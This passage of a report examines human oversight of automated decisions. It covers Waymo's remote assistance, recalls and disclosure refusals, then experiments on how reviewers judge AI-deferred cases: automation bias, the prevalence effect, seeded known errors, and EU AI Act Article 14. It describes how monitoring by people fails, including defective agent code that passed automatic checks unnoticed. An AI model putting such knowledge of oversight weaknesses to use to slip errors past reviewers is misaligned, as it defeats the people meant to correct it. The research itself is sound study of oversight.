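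In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) adds that the regulator keeps the total number confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The number of later incidents that involved an assistant's answer is not publicly known. In mid-November the NTSB was still investigating the school bus cases and had not determined a probable cause.

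### Refusals to disclose request rates

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance and how often the answers change what the vehicle does. All seven refused to give the rate, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility argued that companies count requests too differently for a fair comparison. Motional gave only a breakdown by type. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these percentages do not show whether the total rose or fell.

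Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its system drives. This is partly right, because a company can halve its requests by making its cars less cautious, and a car that asks about every school bus may be safer than one that never does. If companies had to publish only this number, they would have a reason to suppress useful questions.

Whether 70 assistants are enough for 3,000 vehicles depends on how often the cars ask for confirmation. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. If each answer took 30 seconds, as in the invented example, 70 assistants could keep up with an average of one request every 2.8 miles. They would have almost no spare capacity if the cars asked once every 3 miles, but could handle a surge of more than thirty times the average if the cars asked once every 100 miles.

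The average rate would not be enough either, because the staff failed when requests peaked. A regulator would learn more from the highest number of requests in any ten minutes, the longest waiting times and the share of answers that later proved wrong. Waymo has been reluctant to release even data on past failures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January the company refused to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, again citing trade secrets. It disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, according to SFCTA, it still would not say how long the vehicles had obstructed traffic or when it would be able to respond faster.

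Markey's office focused largely on Waymo's use of staff abroad, whose connection to the cars has a median one-way delay of about 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 from within the United States. That difference of a tenth of a second matters for remote driving, but it matters little for a stationary car that may wait minutes in a queue. The Austin case is also weak evidence against overseas staff, since the assistant was in Michigan. The office is more convincing when it uses the case to question the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

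No federal standards govern remote assistance, according to the same report. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the road safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices and said he was working on legislation.

### The incidents of November 2026

Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles, and the company recalled all of them in November 2026. It did so because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had already banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a police vehicle that was deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is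 Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

Neither Waymo nor the regulators have said publicly whether these cars asked for help. If a car mistakes a police roadblock for ordinary slow traffic, nothing prompts it to request help, so adding more remote assistants would make no difference. The scan reader that mistook an apple for a prosthesis with high confidence had the same weakness.

On 18 November Waymo also paused its service in San Francisco because several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A flood, like a power cut, affects many cars at once, but marking an area as having no power does not help a car judge whether the water ahead is too deep. Waymo would need a separate way to recognise each kind of shared problem, or a general limit on how many cars may wait for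 help in one area before it stops sending more.

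## How well people judge the cases they are sent

The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was a single case, so it is little evidence of how often reviewers go wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that the share of cases a system defers does not measure what happens to them afterwards. Several methods in earlier sections assume that the reviewer is always right, but in experiments real reviewers were right much less often.

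### What to tell a reviewer

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge a deferred case differently depending on what they know about it. An AI system decided whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal, and deferred about 1% of them to people. 198 online participants each judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

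| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from averages in the paper. People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Their accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with no message, or one more correct answer in about 29 photographs. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture.

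The gain might be smaller in practice. Participants saw the deferral message on only half of the photographs, although the AI had deferred all of them, so the message seemed to mark the hard ones. In a real queue, the message would appear on every case.

Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their average accuracy because they followed it more when it was wrong. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had judged correctly and fell by 8.7 points on those it had misjudged. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half. Given these two effects, showing the prediction would raise average accuracy if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the cases it sent.

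### Why flagged cases are harder than average

Volunteers who had labelled the photographs used to tune the system were right about 96% of the time, while the participants who saw no message were right on 58.4% of the deferred photographs. Some of this gap arose because the two groups were different people and because half of the photographs were ones the AI had got wrong. But deferral also selects hard cases. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

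People and AI systems also tend to find the same cases hard, such as photographs of a distant or camouflaged animal. Without seeing the AI's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI had judged correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, so they were close to guessing on the errors they were meant to correct. Flags based on surprise probably select hard cases too, since few reviewers will have seen a similar decision if the records contain few precedents.

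Suppose a reviewer is right on 98% of easy decisions and 70% of hard ones, and one decision in ten is hard. The reviewer would be right on about 95% of all decisions, but on only 70% of the ones they are sent if the monitor sends only hard decisions.

This difference matters a great deal at the water utility, where an error costs 500 euros and a review costs 5. If the reviewer is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, and overturning a right one also costs 500 euros, then a review at 95% accuracy is worthwhile when the decision has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. At 70% accuracy, that chance must be above 31%, because a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time would introduce more errors than they corrected if the system were wrong less often than that.

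### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias can lower accuracy further. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions may have helped the readers, so these differences probably overstate the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion.

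Fluent text is also hard to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked on tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the failures they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have identified the missed defects. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

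Automation bias is not universal, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected it and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers with little reason to care about the result. All four that did not detect it tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did detect it in such experts had much weaker evidence. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a majority of radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases and were right in 76 of them. The radiologists could overrule the AI well, but these figures don't include the AI errors they accepted.

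Reviewers can also ignore an AI system that is right. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers 1,143 cases in which radiologists were free to use an AI system's reading. They were right in 93.4% of cases, compared with 94.1% for the AI alone. The AI detected 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and missed 37 that they found.

### Approving by habit

About 17% of the flagged decisions in the first section's example were real errors. A reviewer who approved them all without looking would be right about five times in six but would correct none of the errors. This is one way alert fatigue can develop.

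Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

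Feedback can teach people to be more reluctant to identify a type of case when it becomes rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) reduced the share of cancerous cells from 50% to 20% partway through, without telling participants how common such cells were. Participants who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous. Without feedback, the change had little or no effect. The pattern was weaker in medical experts than in novices. Novices who had feedback first also stayed reluctant in the next part of the experiment, when half of the cells were cancerous again and they no longer received feedback.

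A reviewer who wants as many right answers as possible should approve any decision that is more likely right than wrong. But if a missed error costs 500 euros and a needless change costs 50, the reviewer should change any decision with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. Feedback that counts only right and wrong answers therefore trains reviewers to use the wrong threshold.

When reviewers get no feedback, a lopsided queue can also cause the opposite mistake, in which they misjudge the common cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, had 226 people classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. An exploratory analysis suggests that a long run of identical answers may have made them doubt their own judgement. In a queue of mostly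 false alarms, reviewers without feedback might start to overturn correct decisions.

Deferral can itself make the mix of cases in a queue uneven. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. A warning might reduce reviewers' doubts about long runs, but the students in the cell experiment knew the mix and still missed half of the rare targets.

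### Showing the reason for a flag

A reason helps most when the reviewer can check it quickly. In some of the programming tasks, the automatic checks failed and a comment described the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily recognised these faults but not the silent ones. Similarly, if a prescription monitor flagged a dose as ten times the usual one, a pharmacist could quickly verify that, whereas a surprise score of 5.6 bits would give them nothing to verify.

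There is weaker evidence that longer explanations help people judge decisions correctly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Designers should therefore test whether an explanation helps people reject wrong decisions, because people can review faster and be satisfied with the explanation without judging more accurately.

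The screen should also make it as easy to correct a decision as to approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

### Hiding the AI's answer

The Serengeti results favour hiding the AI's answer from reviewers, but they also show why overall accuracy is a poor way to judge this remedy. If 17% of flagged decisions were wrong and the AI's answer had the same effects as in that experiment, showing it would raise reviewers' overall accuracy by nearly three points, because most of the answers would be right. But it would lower their accuracy by 8.7 points on the wrong decisions, which the review is meant to catch.

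Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a drawback to hiding the AI's prediction. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing problems, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI system predicted each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, it withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the system had flagged its prediction as potentially harmful.

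| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or given more weight to the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory. Users of a system that shows some answers and hides others may therefore need training in what a missing answer means.

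Another option is to show the AI's answer after the person has recorded a judgement, as the safety net in the German breast screening study did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments, they changed 38 correct judgements to wrong ones and 29 wrong judgements to correct ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order with people from the US Military Academy and the general public, and measured a rate of automation bias below 10% in both groups.

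These rates are far lower than the drop in the mammogram experiment, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. In the tissue study, however, the advice still did slightly more harm than good. Recording the first judgement also lets the organisation measure how accurate its reviewers are without the AI. But reviews take longer, because the reviewer has to work out an answer even when the AI's proposal would have been quick to confirm.

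### Seeding known errors

An organisation can mix cases with known answers into the queue and tell reviewers whether they judged those cases correctly. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. One third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with feedback also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal ones. When half of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

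Seeding thus moves the reviewers' threshold, which is useful if missed errors do more harm than false alarms, but it does not necessarily make reviewers better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones. If known cases made up a third of the queue, the 2,390 daily flags in the first section would require 1,195 extra reviews, which would take about 60 hours a day at three minutes each.

Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no gave better results. Epping and colleagues used cases with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's corrected probabilities, and then corrected the average. When 20% of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, the group missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the normal ones. Nine people who voted yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Few organisations can assign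 nine reviewers to each case, but one reviewer's probabilities can be useful if the organisation applies its own threshold, based on how serious it considers each kind of error.

The effect of catching an error may fade quickly. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and across all tasks a previous visible failure made no difference. The effect of showing people their results may last longer. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. There was no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the gain.

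### Choosing reviewers and adding second ones

*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared facial recognition algorithms with human judgements of how similar two faces look. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard face recognition test. Their ability varied widely, and those with higher scores agreed more with the algorithms. According to Mendoza College of Business, where one of the researchers works, the race of the participant and of the face also mattered. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi says the average person may be no better than a given algorithm and recommends measuring each reviewer's ability.

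The study did not measure how many false matches people catch. Choosing reviewers who are best at recognising faces should reduce mistakes overall, but if their judgements are much like the algorithm's, both might mistake the same lookalikes for a match. A test for reviewers should therefore include false matches from the algorithm.

The programming study also supports testing for skill. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. However, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

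Support for rotating reviewers is weaker, because none of these experiments tested it directly. The participants who judged 150 galaxies did not get worse over the session, so tiredness was not the problem there. The novices stayed reluctant after cancerous cells became common again, which suggests that a reviewer can carry a habit from one queue to the next. Rotation may need to include new feedback as well as a new task.

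A second review helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, a majority vote misses 22%. If each misses 51.1%, as the students did with rare cells, the vote misses 51.6%. In practice, Epping and colleagues found that majority votes of seven missed more rare cells than individuals did.

Stopping a decision when either of two reviewers objects avoids this problem. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, two who each miss 51.1% of errors would together miss 26%, but two who each wrongly object to 10% of correct decisions would together object to 19%. German breast screening sends disagreements between reviewers to a conference, which limits the false alarms but takes more staff time.

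### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, list it among the design requirements that fall mainly on the companies that provide such systems. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

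- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

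Awareness alone may not improve reviewers' judgment much. The programmers knew from their instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed most of the silent defects. The clinicians had to confirm that a deferral expressed no opinion about the patient, but they still missed more treatments when the AI deferred. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider could meet its wording with a warning on the screen. Tests with planted errors would show whether the oversight works.

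The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The second confirmation adds little if both people mistake the same resemblance for a match.
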